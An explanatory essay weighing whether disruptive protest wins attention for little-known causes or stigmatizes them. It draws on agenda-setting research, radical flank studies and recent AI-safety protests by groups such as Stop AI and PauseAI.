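# Radical protest for little-known causes: does it win attention or create stigma?

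## What issue salience is and what a radical flank does

Disruptive protest is nonviolent action that interrupts other people's activity, such as a blockade or an occupation. Activists have used it both for causes that almost everyone already knew about, such as ending racial segregation, and for causes that hardly anyone did. Sociologists, political scientists and psychologists have studied its effects on public opinion for decades and still disagree about them. When a cause is little known, some researchers think disruption finally gets it noticed, while others think it draws attention in a way that badly damages the cause.

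*Expert survey on social movements and protest* (Apollo Surveys, 2023) gives the example of a blockade at a meat distribution plant. Suppose someone who has never thought about how farmers keep chickens reads in a short news report that activists have chained themselves to the plant's gates, lorries have queued for six hours and police have arrested eleven people. One line near the end mentions what the activists want. The reader now knows that the cause exists, but nearly everything they know about it concerns lorries and arrests. People may often learn about protests this way. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) points out that they may come across a single report of a single action, with no moderate group for comparison.

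### Awareness, salience and support

Whether the activists at the gate gained anything depends on which of three outcomes we measure. Issue awareness is whether people have heard of an issue and know roughly what it is. Issue salience is how readily the issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among their concerns. Issue support is whether they agree with what a movement wants done. The blockade raised this reader's awareness, may have raised salience for a day or two, and could have pushed support in either direction.

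Awareness, salience and support often diverge. Practically every American has heard of gun violence, yet Guo, Mays and colleagues (2019), in *What makes gun violence a (less) prominent issue?*, note that Americans continue to rank it below other issues, except for brief spikes after the deadliest mass shootings, and that they split along party lines over it. An issue that few people bring up unprompted can also have substantial support. Farmed animals are not among the British public's top 20 issues, according to Apollo Surveys, but 37.1% of Swiss voters backed a ban on factory farming. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different countries. A protest can also raise concern about an issue while lowering support for the movement, as extreme climate protests did in an experiment covered by Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

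Awareness and support are fairly easy to measure. Pollsters ask people how much they have heard about an issue, sometimes adding a factual question to check their claims, and whether they favour a given policy. Salience is harder to measure. Pollsters usually use the most-important-problem question, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, so the question doesn't suggest an issue to them, but they can give only one answer, or at most a few.

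*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) shows how much the wording of the question matters. In September 2009, in the wake of the financial crisis, the researchers randomly assigned about 900 American adults to different versions. Asked the usual question, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When another group was asked to name the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop it, the environment came top with 25%, and the economy fell to 10%. A larger follow-up with nearly 3,500 people tested the changes in wording separately. Asking about the world instead of the country added about ten percentage points to mentions of the environment, asking about the future added six, and the clause about nothing being done added two. It seems that many Americans were worried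 about the climate in 2009 but named the economy because they could give only one answer.

The problem is worse for a small cause. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that in recent American surveys the most common single answer, inflation, came from only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents. Part of the gap from 2009 is probably due to counting, since WashU tallied individual terms, whereas Yeager and colleagues combined the economy with unemployment. If the top answer gets only 7%, the share naming a cause with a modest following will round to about zero. Suppose a campaign tripled the share of people who name its issue, from 0.2% to 0.6%. In a poll of 1,000 people that is four extra respondents, well within the sampling error. If the share doesn't change after a protest, that is therefore weak evidence that the protest failed to raise salience.

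There is also a conceptual muddle. Political scientists write about salience constantly and seldom define it, complains Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, and the usual question mixes up how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. Wlezien's model keeps the two apart. Each person gives each issue a weight, *b*, for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. The person also wants a certain state of affairs, *S*, and perceives an actual one, *Q*. In its simplest form the size of the problem is then

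*b* × |*S* − *Q*|

and the person names whichever issue has the largest product.

Suppose someone gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and farmed animals a weight of 0.3. The gap between wish and reality is 2 for the economy and 3 for the animals. Multiplying weight by gap gives 1.0 for the economy and 0.9 for the animals, so this person tells a pollster "the economy". Then the economy recovers and its gap shrinks to 1. Its product drops to 0.5, and the same person now answers "farm animals", although activists have done nothing and the person's views on animals have not changed. A recession would have the opposite effect and could erase a movement's gains in the polls.

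Wlezien found something like this in Gallup data. Between 1973 and 2000, more people named the economy when economic indicators worsened. From 1945 to 1972, mentions of the economy and of foreign affairs also tended to move in opposite directions, though that trade-off later vanished. Changing the wording from "problem" to "issue" does not fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers to the two versions, found them strikingly similar and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

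### Two conditions behind "low salience"

An issue can rank at the bottom of the polls because people have never heard of it or because they know about it but care more about other things. Answers to the most-important-problem question look the same either way, since nobody names the issue. The two cases differ in Wlezien's model. Someone who has never heard of an issue has no preferred state of affairs, *S*, and so no gap to weigh. Someone who knows about gun violence has both, but the weighted gap is larger for inflation.

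Arguments about radical protest often overlook the difference between an issue people don't know and one they know but rarely think about. The worry that a blockade will give people a lasting bad first impression of a cause applies to those who don't know the issue. Someone who has followed the gun debate for twenty years won't get their idea of it from a roadblock. They may well dislike the protesters, but that is a separate concern. The argument that disruption wins attention requires only that people rank the issue low, because a reminder can work on a neglected issue as well as on a new one. So for a cause that everyone knows and few think about, the case for disruption is largely unchanged, while the objection about first impressions is much weaker.

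Many causes fall somewhere in between. Nearly everyone knows that meat comes from animals, but far fewer people could describe the sheds where chickens are raised for meat. AI risk may be similar, in that many people have heard of it but few know what it involves.

Awareness and support together make a simple grid. Apollo Surveys used one in its questionnaire for scholars of protest, with an example in each cell:

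| | Low public support | High public support |
|---|---|---|
| **Low awareness** | Farmed animal advocacy | Traffic safety |
| **High awareness** | Opposition to vaccination | Climate change |

The grid is useful because what a movement needs depends on the cell it starts in. Traffic safety campaigners have the public's agreement but not its attention. Opponents of vaccination already have attention, and more of it will not help them unless they also persuade people. Advocates for farmed animals have little of either, so a tactic that gains attention but loses goodwill could leave them better or worse off.

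But traffic safety is an odd example of low awareness. Everyone knows that people die on the roads, but they give the issue low priority, so in the terms above it has high awareness and low salience. Even farmed animals are an imperfect example, at least in Switzerland, where a national vote brought factory farming to every voter's attention. The top row of the grid mixes unknown issues with known but neglected ones, and a scholar who rates disruption as "effective" for that row could be thinking of either kind.

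### How news coverage sets the agenda

Few people see a blockade in person. Most learn about it from the news, so any effect on salience depends on journalists' choices. The main theory here is agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. It goes back to *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a 1972 article by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about. They also measured how much space and prominence each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town. The emphasis on issues in major news items correlated at +.97 with the emphasis in voters' answers.

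That number is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a handful of campaign issues in one town at one moment, with all the voters' answers pooled. Later work found weaker but still substantial links. McCombs reports that the vast majority of such comparisons yield correlations of +.50 or better, and that news magazine coverage across the 1960s correlated at +.78 with answers to Gallup's question. These correlations don't show which way the influence runs. Editors may cover what already worries their readers, or editors and readers may both be responding to the same war or riot.

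Iyengar and colleagues (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, called the result of a decade of such studies "considerable confusion" and turned to experiments. They altered the mix of stories in television newscasts, and viewers generally came to rate the problems with extra coverage as more important. Decades later, King, Schneer and White (2017) ran a much larger field experiment, reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. Twitter posts on the broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or some 13,000 extra posts over the week. Posts don't directly measure concern, and people who post about policy are an unusual group. But because the timing was random,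 the outlets can't merely have been following the conversation.

News appears to be much worse at changing people's minds. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a very large German news site, to compare the effects of true and false news in four experiments about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Each experiment had between about 3,250 and 4,300 participants. What people read strongly affected their factual knowledge but had roughly no effect, at least in the short term, on their political attitudes or policy preferences. This may not hold for an obscure cause, because most adults already have opinions on each of the four topics, and a reader with no opinion might be easier to persuade.

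A better-supported reason to think that little-known causes are different comes from *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004), a review of the field. It concludes that the link between coverage and public concern is strongest for issues outside most people's daily lives, such as foreign policy or government scandal. People notice rising prices when they shop, whatever the papers print, but they have no similar direct experience of conditions inside a chicken shed or most other things an obscure movement might protest about.

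The first level of agenda-setting concerns whether people think about an issue. The second concerns which of its attributes they think about, such as its cause, its victims or the people who raise it. Journalists have room for only a few attributes, and audiences tend to focus on the same ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. Their readers could give "AI risk" equal thought but have different harms in mind.

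The attributes of an issue that news coverage emphasizes can affect the issue's salience. Between 1992 and 1994 the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate was falling. Weaver and colleagues report that concern followed newspaper coverage of crime in general (a correlation of +.70) and followed stories about threats to ordinary people somewhat more closely (+.78). Gang fights in distant cities did not worry Texans much. More coverage can also lower an issue's salience if it suggests there is little to worry about. During the 1990 German election campaign the tabloid *Bild* printed more and more about the former East Germany, nearly all of it cheerful, and the more people read the paper, the less important they later thought the region's problems were.

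When a group protests, the protest itself is the attribute most likely to crowd out the others. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, from a University of Hamburg blog, summarizes research on German coverage of two climate groups. Journalists usually presented Fridays for Future, known for its school strikes, together with its demands. They presented the Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, mainly in terms of extremism and criminality. German readers had heard about the climate from many other sources, so this coverage could affect their view of the Last Generation without forming their whole idea of the issue. The reader described at the start had no other information. Even so, Weaver and colleagues note that news coverage tends to influence which attributes people notice more than whether they judge them good or bad.

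### The radical flank effect

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its moderate part. A radical flank effect is the gain or loss that the flank causes for the moderates. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines adds that what counts as radical depends on how legitimate outsiders consider a group's aims, language and tactics. For example, Hendrik Meyer, who led the research on German coverage, suggested to Climate Matters that blocking cars in Germany may offend people the way violence does elsewhere.

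The effect can be positive or negative. It is positive when radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and officials or donors who want to calm things down turn to the people they can work with. It is negative when outsiders lump everyone together and blame the moderates for what the radicals did. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines set out to discover which had prevailed in the American civil rights movement, where a popular view held that black radicals had done more harm than good. Morgan (1990) explains in a review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, that Haines examined the income civil rights organizations received from outside sources, among them churches, unions, foundations, corporations and the government. Haines concluded that growing radicalism had helped the mainstream organizations.

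Donations are a concrete but narrow measure. Foundation officers in the 1960s could tell the civil rights organizations apart, but we can't assume the average newspaper reader can do the same. Researchers have since studied the public directly. Social Change Lab, a research group, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, and found a positive flank effect for the more moderate Friends of the Earth. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups usually change public opinion of the moderates, for better or worse, and that the change is more likely to be harmful when the radicals turn violent.

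All of these cases involve large movements with well-known moderates. Social Change Lab thought it plausible that the positive effect works best under those conditions, where people can easily distinguish the radical faction from the moderate one. The reader who learned about farmed animals from the blockade at the meat plant can't do that without also hearing of the campaigners who lobby ministers and negotiate with supermarkets. Until then, the reader sees the activists at the gate as the whole movement and knows of no moderates who could look reasonable by comparison.

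## The view that disruption gives an unknown cause the attention it lacks

People who defend disruption would still count that reader's new awareness as progress. A week earlier the reader had never heard of the cause, so no moderate group could have won the reader's support. Now the reader knows something about it that a moderate group could build on, even if most of it concerns lorries and arrests.

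James Özden, then the director of Social Change Lab, made this case in full in *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (Waging Nonviolence, 2022), after Just Stop Oil activists threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 78% of British people said that disruption makes protesters less likely to succeed. But Common Dreams quotes Özden as saying that academics who study social movements consider strategic disruption the most important tactical factor in a movement's success.

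Climate change was already well known in 2022, but activists against AI have made much the same argument for a newer cause. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Remmelt (2024), an organizer of Stop AI, a group known for civil disobedience, hoped that a sit-in at OpenAI's gate would help by "raising public attention to the recklessness of AI corporations" and show worried people that they could speak out too. Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded the group, had earlier fasted over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge in a protest about abortion. "Civil resistance works," he said from the bridge, in a video that UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes, but nearly everyone already knew about the issue he was protesting.

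### The premises

For a cause that few people have heard of, the argument needs five premises:

1. A cause that everyone ignores cannot win.
2. Journalists look for conflict and novelty, so they report disruption and skip the ordinary march.
3. An unknown cause has little goodwill to lose.
4. Curiosity leads some people from the protest to the arguments behind it.
5. Moderates then have an audience to talk to.

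Social Change Lab applied the point about ignored causes to AI in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025). It described people's grievances about AI as "fragmented and largely under the radar" and warned that it might be too late to act by the time everyone could see the risks. Before his week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, Michael Trazzi had found a brief PauseAI protest frustrating and wanted something harder to ignore. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says you put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

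The premise is false if taken literally, because Transformer lists several concessions that AI safety advocates won by working quietly with officials, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. A more defensible version is that a cause without public backing can win concessions but struggles to keep them once someone powerful wants to remove them.

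The claim about journalists has better evidence. Özden points out that small groups with placards are common, whereas people seldom climb a 450-foot bridge mast to block an oil route. The soup protest got almost 50 million views on Twitter alone. *Go Mobilize?*, which compares AI protests with earlier protests against genetically modified crops, notes that both received far more coverage than their size would suggest.

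However, the protests that get the most coverage may explain their cause the least, which matters most when readers don't already know about it. Researchers use the term "action logic" for how clearly a protest connects to its cause. Throwing soup at a painting, for example, has much less action logic than blocking an oil depot. Faunalytics' *Do Protests Need To Make Sense To Make Money?* summarizes research in which more disruptive protests with less action logic brought in more media coverage and more donations.

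Özden argues that activists can be disliked without harming their cause. In the last of three surveys in April 2022, only 18.1% of British respondents supported Just Stop Oil's protests, but support for the climate policies it backed had not fallen. Özden's explanation is that climate change will affect everyone, so people would hurt themselves by turning against climate policy out of annoyance. This explanation applies only to people who already believe in the problem. For an unknown cause, the argument has to be that people who haven't heard of it have no support to withdraw.

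The closest test of this view is *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen, 2010), which tracked the weekly sales of 244 novels around the time the *New York Times* reviewed them. A bad review cut sales by about 15% for well-established authors but raised them by about 45% for authors who had published at most one earlier book. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the one for established authors is based on only 23 books.

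The researchers also ran an experiment with 252 people, some of whom read a review of a novel that didn't exist. A bad review made people less willing to buy the book if they were asked soon afterward. But when people first had to complete a long series of unrelated tasks, those who had read a bad review were about as willing to buy it as those who had read a good one. Berger and colleagues think people remember having heard of an unfamiliar product but forget whether what they heard was good or bad.

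This is somewhat encouraging for obscure activists. But the delay lasted only a few filler tasks, while a campaign may take months. More importantly, sales figures count only buyers, so they leave out people who hate the sound of a novel. Leaving out such people matters more for a cause, because they can vote against it.

Curiosity is harder to judge. The news site TriplePundit describes research which found that interest in ideas introduced by the Black Lives Matter movement was still about ten times as high as before a year after most of the protests. But those protests were enormous and followed a notorious killing, so a handful of people at an office gate may arouse much less interest. One commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the strike would get attention almost entirely from people already open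 to its message.

People who look into a cause also have to find its case convincing. In its press release for the 2024 sit-in, Stop AI put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction at more than 99%. One reader, who posts as titotal, told Remmelt that this made the group look like an "easily dismissible crank", and Remmelt broadly accepted the criticism. Stop AI also gave 14% as the low end of experts' estimates. Another reader pointed out that 14% was the mean answer in the survey the group relied on, and that the median was 5%. A newcomer who checked that figure would have had a reason to distrust the group.

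A radical flank can help moderate groups when it "raises the salience of a topic and all boats rise", Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer. Rogers's example is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said they had failed. Social Change Lab nonetheless credits them with massively raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress and the government changed some of its policies. This is a good example for a neglected cause but less informative about an unknown one, because people already knew that houses lose heat.

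Moderates gain only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals, as Özden accepts. Newer movements can't count on that. PauseAI rejects law-breaking, and Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she had "kicked out" Stop AI's founders over tactics. Fortune still introduced both as anti-AI groups facing questions after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive.

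### Özden's objection to experiments

Laboratory evidence seems to count against disruption. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported that people who learned about an extreme protest supported the movement less than people who learned about a moderate one. Critics of the soup-throwers shared the paper widely. Özden (2022), in *Why I could be wrong about SoupGate*, praised the research but replied that it leaves out much of the reason for being disruptive. Everyone in such an experiment hears about a protest, because the researchers make sure of it. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone hears about a small march, and millions heard about the soup. Özden therefore multiplies two numbers:

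total effect on support = effect per view × number of views

Suppose 100,000 people hear about a march and it wins over 2% of them, while five million hear about a blockade and it wins over 0.5%. The march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade gains 25,000. An experiment would correctly find that the march was four times as persuasive per person reached, but activists who followed that result would choose the tactic that gained them fewer supporters.

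Özden also noticed that five of the paper's six experiments had no control group that saw no protest. Those five could show that an extreme protest did worse than a moderate one, but not that it did worse than no protest. Willer replied that activists usually choose between kinds of protest, not whether to protest at all. That is a fair reply for a large movement, but the missing comparison matters more for an obscure one, because a quiet protest that nobody hears about may be no different from not protesting.

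The few results that include such a comparison disagree. Özden cites a 2020 study by Bugden in which civil disobedience raised support compared with no protest, but less than a peaceful protest did. In the one experiment by Feinberg and colleagues with a no-protest group, an extreme protest against Donald Trump, a road blockade, increased support for him. Özden doubts that this tells us much about throwing soup, since participants saw a news report saying that the blockade was forcing drivers into oncoming traffic.

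Özden prefers opinion polls because they measure both reach and persuasion. Social Change Lab polled about 2,000 people on each of three dates in 2022, one before the Just Stop Oil protests and two after they had begun, and found no loss of support for climate policies. But polls three weeks apart can't separate the effect of the protests from that of other news. These polls also covered an issue on which most people had already made up their minds.

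Judging a tactic only by its effect on a captive audience does underrate disruption, but a larger audience also multiplies any harm. If a blockade drives away 1 person in 200, five million views will drive away 25,000 people. Özden says that whether the average exposure helps or hurts is "very important", and is quite unsure whether the soup protest helped. Özden also thinks some actions clearly do harm, such as Extinction Rebellion's disruption of rush-hour trains at Canning Town, a mostly working-class part of London.

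The average effect also depends on the audience. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Social Change Lab's report on the M25 blockades, found signs of polarization. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who already identified strongly with a moderate climate group, but with less support among those who identified with it only weakly. Hardly anyone already identifies strongly with a moderate group working on an unknown cause.

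### An invented example

The figures below are made up. They show what might happen to a little-known cause after a blockade. All rows except the last are percentages of the whole public.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the cause | 10% | 40% |
| Know about it and support it | 6% | 18% |
| Know about it and don't support it | 4% | 22% |
| Support among those who know | 60% | 45% |

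The activists' supporters have tripled, but most people who know about the cause now don't support it, which wasn't so before. Both the activists and their critics can therefore cite accurate figures for their side.

If nobody in the original 10% has changed their mind, the blockade reached a new 30%, made up of 12% who support the cause and 18% who don't. In that case the cause has lost no supporters. Its approval rate fell because the newcomers are less likely to support it than the people who already knew about it, many of whom had probably gone looking for it. Other publicity, such as a television documentary, might also have lowered the rate.

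Whether the blockade helped depends on how many of those 18 points are opponents. Suppose each supporter counts as +1, each opponent as −1, and anyone who is indifferent or has never heard of the cause as 0. If all 18 are opponents, the score is 12 − 18 = −6, an average of −0.2 per person reached, and reaching twice as many new people in the same proportions would make it −12. If only 5 are opponents and the other 13 are indifferent, the score is 12 − 5 = +7, and doubling the reach would make it +14. The table would look the same in both cases, so a poll that asks only whether people support the cause can't show whether the blockade helped or harmed it.

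Counting an opponent as heavily as a supporter makes sense for a movement that has to win a referendum. But a tiny group may care more about finding its first thousand donors and volunteers, and for that purpose the 12 points of new supporters matter most. In the research Faunalytics summarizes, each additional protest in the same week brought in 20 more donations. Speakers at a 2025 Social Change Lab webinar similarly reported that disruptive actions with little action logic lowered support for the group responsible but often energized its committed base. A young movement could reasonably accept that trade-off for a while, provided the opponents it makes don't organize or get in the way later.

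### What would refute the view

Polls showing that people strongly dislike the protesters would not refute this view, since its defenders expect that. Another experiment in which a march persuades better than a blockade would not refute it either. Even a real loss of support might be too small to matter. The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt's finding that disruptive climate protests raise attention but cause a small backlash over policy. A defender could accept that backlash if the gain in attention was large enough.

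History is also a poor test, because hardly anyone keeps track of the hated protesters whose causes failed. Özden's 2022 article ends with protesters whom people once hated and now admire, including Martin Luther King Jr., whom more than 60% of Americans viewed unfavourably in 1966. But King is remembered partly because the civil rights movement won so much. Özden later discussed this kind of confirmation bias in a post on the blog *Understanding Social Change*, titled "Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements".

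The view would be weakened if journalists gave disruptive protests for obscure causes no more coverage than quiet ones, or if they gave more and awareness of the cause still didn't rise. Evidence that officials stopped meeting moderate campaigners after a blockade would also count against it. The most direct test would be to randomly assign people who have never heard of a cause to read about a blockade for it, a march for it or neither. Some months later, researchers would ask them whether they support the cause, oppose it or don't care, and multiply the results by the number of people each kind of protest reaches in practice. If those who read about the blockade were more hostile on balance than those who read about neither protest, wider coverage would only increase the harm to the cause.

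## The view that disruption stigmatizes a cause nobody else has described

Some people who want AI development to slow down or stop expect protest to produce that hostility. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that most people have no opinion yet about whether AI could destroy humanity, and that protests would make "those crazy fringe protestors" their first exposure to the idea. Ruthenis thought this would gravely damage every later attempt to persuade them. Ruthenis was criticizing PauseAI, whose lawful protests in San Francisco drew 25 to 40 people. If protests like these carry that risk, a blockade or a hunger strike should carry a greater one.

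Mikhail Samin made a similar case against the 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Samin shared the strikers' fear of AI and admired their courage, but wished they hadn't started. Samin argued that a hunger strike can be powerful when it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. In Samin's view, a few outsiders protesting at an AI company didn't meet those conditions. Samin also didn't expect publicity to help much, because people who see no reason to halt AI development would learn from a hunger strike that someone is very frightened, but not that many scientists share the fear, or why. Samin therefore thought the strikes were more likely to marginalize the idea than to spread it.

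### How a bad impression could become a stigma

On this view, a protest shows anger but conveys little argument. People who know nothing else about the cause form a lasting judgement of it from the protesters, and they know of no moderate group to compare the protesters with. Experts and officials then avoid the subject because they don't want to share the protesters' reputation. Each of these claims is easier to believe about an unknown cause than about climate change.

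After decades of news about carbon emissions, someone who sees activists blocking an oil depot already knows most of their argument, but someone who sees a banner about superintelligence may know none of the argument behind it. Ruthenis pointed out in the comments under *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* that a flyer can at least link to a longer explanation, whereas a passer-by can't tell whether the people at a protest are careful thinkers with expert support or a mob. Slogans don't explain the argument either. Techdirt lists several used by Stop AI, including "AI Will Kill Us All", which states a conclusion without giving a reason.

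*Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism* (2024) argues that people would judge the cause by its protesters' image alone. The post describes PauseAI's members as good and thoughtful, but says the group resembles activists who attack artworks and block roads, so the public will trust its arguments less. It offers no evidence about what the public thinks.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI called the fear of a backlash "baseless" and told Ruthenis that few people outside their own online circles would associate the group with anti-technology terrorism. When Ruthenis asked what research she had done, Elmore answered that no great dataset exists, so neither of them had much evidence. A PauseAI organizer then described how people respond to the group's flyers. The organizer reported that people become more interested once they hear that the subject is AI, that the most suspicious are those who think the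 activists are in favour of it, and that between a quarter and a half are open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. This is one activist's account, and people who stop to talk aren't typical. But it suggests that many strangers already have feelings about AI that don't depend on their impression of the protesters. The argument about stigma may therefore apply less to AI than to a cause people have never heard of.

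The same organizer recalled seeing Extinction Rebellion protests and disliking the methods but liking the goal, and counted that reaction as a win for the protesters. It may well be one for climate change, but only someone who already has an opinion of the goal can react that way.

When a cause has no visible moderates, it is even harder for the public to separate the cause from its protesters. Leicht (2025), in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks the public is very unlikely to tell radicals from moderates in AI safety, partly because the protest groups and the policy organizations may share funders. Most of the expert discussion has also happened out of public view, so protests would be more visible than anything the experts had said.

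Ruthenis's argument that the judgement lasts has a weakness. It relies on a paper about changing public opinion, according to which persuasion, meaning an attempt to change what people believe rather than how much weight they give to their existing beliefs, works badly on people who know a lot about a subject. Ruthenis argues that a failed attempt therefore makes the next one harder, because it leaves the listener knowing more. But if a protest conveys almost no information, it can't add much to anyone's knowledge, so it shouldn't make later persuasion much harder. The argument needs another reason for the impression to last, and Ruthenis mentions one in passing, "cached thoughts", which are ready-made verdicts that people repeat without thinking them through again. Research on the primacy effect, the greater weight that early information can have in a judgement, bears on whether this happens.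 Whether the first impression lasts hardly matters for climate change, since one more protest adds little to what people have already heard.

In *tlevin's Shortform*, Trevor Levin (2024) writes that busy policymakers rely on signs of credibility and consensus to evaluate ideas quickly. A radical proposal can make everyone on the same side look unreasonable, which Levin calls "poisoning the well". Levin's example is a magazine article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said governments should be willing to destroy data centres that broke an international ban. Levin regularly heard people bring up "bombing datacenters". Sometimes this seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable, but often people used it as evidence that "doomers" were extreme or didn't understand politics.

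Another forum user, Akash, disagreed. When Akash asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, none mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who couldn't understand why a proposal was moving slowly. This is useful evidence, but an official who shuns a subject is unlikely to take meetings about it, so Akash may not have spoken to the people Levin had in mind. The data centre example also concerns a radical demand, and officials might react differently to a radical tactic used to support a modest demand.

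Climate science is an established field, so climate scientists can carry on with their work while activists glue themselves to roads. A civil servant who takes up an obscure cause doesn't have that protection.

### Why so much depends on whether the judgement lasts

Defenders of disruption can accept nearly all of this argument and still favor disruption if people later forget their dislike and remember the issue, as readers in the experiment by Berger and colleagues seemed to forget that a book's review had been bad. The stigma view therefore depends most on its claim that the judgement lasts.

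In the invented blockade from the previous section, the lasting effect depends on whether hostility fades faster than support. In the bad case, the blockade gained 12 points of supporters and 18 of opponents, a score of −6. If a third of the supporters and two thirds of the opponents stop caring over the next six months, the score becomes 8 − 6 = +2. If a third of each group stops caring, it becomes 8 − 12 = −4. So hostility can do harm without being permanent, but only if it lasts about as well as support does.

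One exception is that a minister who drops a bill during a week of bad publicity may not get another chance to pass it, even if the public has forgotten the protest a month later.

### Three kinds of harm

Critics often say that protest gives AI safety "a bad name". This could mean that people disapprove of the protest group, that they reject the cause, or that professionals who might have taken up the cause would now harm their reputations by doing so. Each can happen without the others. For example, support for climate policies held up even though Just Stop Oil was unpopular. Experiments on whether people identify with protesters help show when disapproval of a group spreads to its cause.

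The reputations of professionals working on a cause can suffer even when much of the public sides with the protesters. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, AI safety organizations condemned the attack while many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). The attack was a violent crime, unlike a sit-in, and social media comments are a poor guide to public opinion. But the online approval is unlikely to have made AI safety more respectable to an official who read about the attack.

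Leicht is mostly concerned with this professional harm. Leicht says senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funds AI safety work and dismissing much of the advice they could link to the main donors. Leicht also argues that an organized movement can make real public support look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill, and Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition looked genuine. PauseAI also campaigned against the ban and evidently didn't spoil the result, though Leicht says its part was too small to matter.

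Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, worried that AI safety could alienate scientists. He imagined two futures for it. In one, it attracts the brightest young researchers, who explore the latest models and later staff the regulators. In the other, it comes to resemble environmentalism, reaching more people but often alienating the most competent people in the field. A reader objected that this contrast assumed the researchers would succeed and the campaigners would fail. The reader argued that researchers could also make progress too slowly, and that a movement like environmentalism could build coalitions and win hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology.

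Some researchers do seem to keep their distance from AI safety. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay on the field's vocabulary, quotes one who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". But the remark doesn't mention protest, and AI safety has had other embarrassments, such as the downfall of one of its donors, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. However, Michael Trazzi reported in *The Hunger Strike to Stop the AI Race* that the strike outside DeepMind had won support from some of the company's employees. Samin had already argued that such sympathy didn't show the strike had changed anyone's mind, because some people at DeepMind were very worried about AI before it began.

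Opinion polls can show whether people disapprove of a group or reject its cause, but not whether a scientist has quietly chosen another topic. A poll that finds no backlash therefore doesn't test for this professional harm.

### The costs of keeping quiet

A cause can also suffer because its supporters worry too much about respectability. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) blames that worry for a ten-year delay in telling the public and politicians about the risk of extinction. Policy experts had warned the campaign group ControlAI that politicians weren't ready to hear about this risk, but the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and persuaded 112 to support its campaign. A commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among those supporters, and noted that 33 had signed a different motion about AI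 that February. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence.

Even a larger total would be little evidence about the effects of disruption, because ControlAI used emails, advertisements and private briefings. Its success suggests that lawmakers will tolerate an alarming message if it is delivered politely. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* likewise argues that people are ready to hear about the danger, and urges bluntness, particularly in policy work. Someone who opposes blockades could agree with all of this and add that polite advocates should reach lawmakers before disruptive protesters do.

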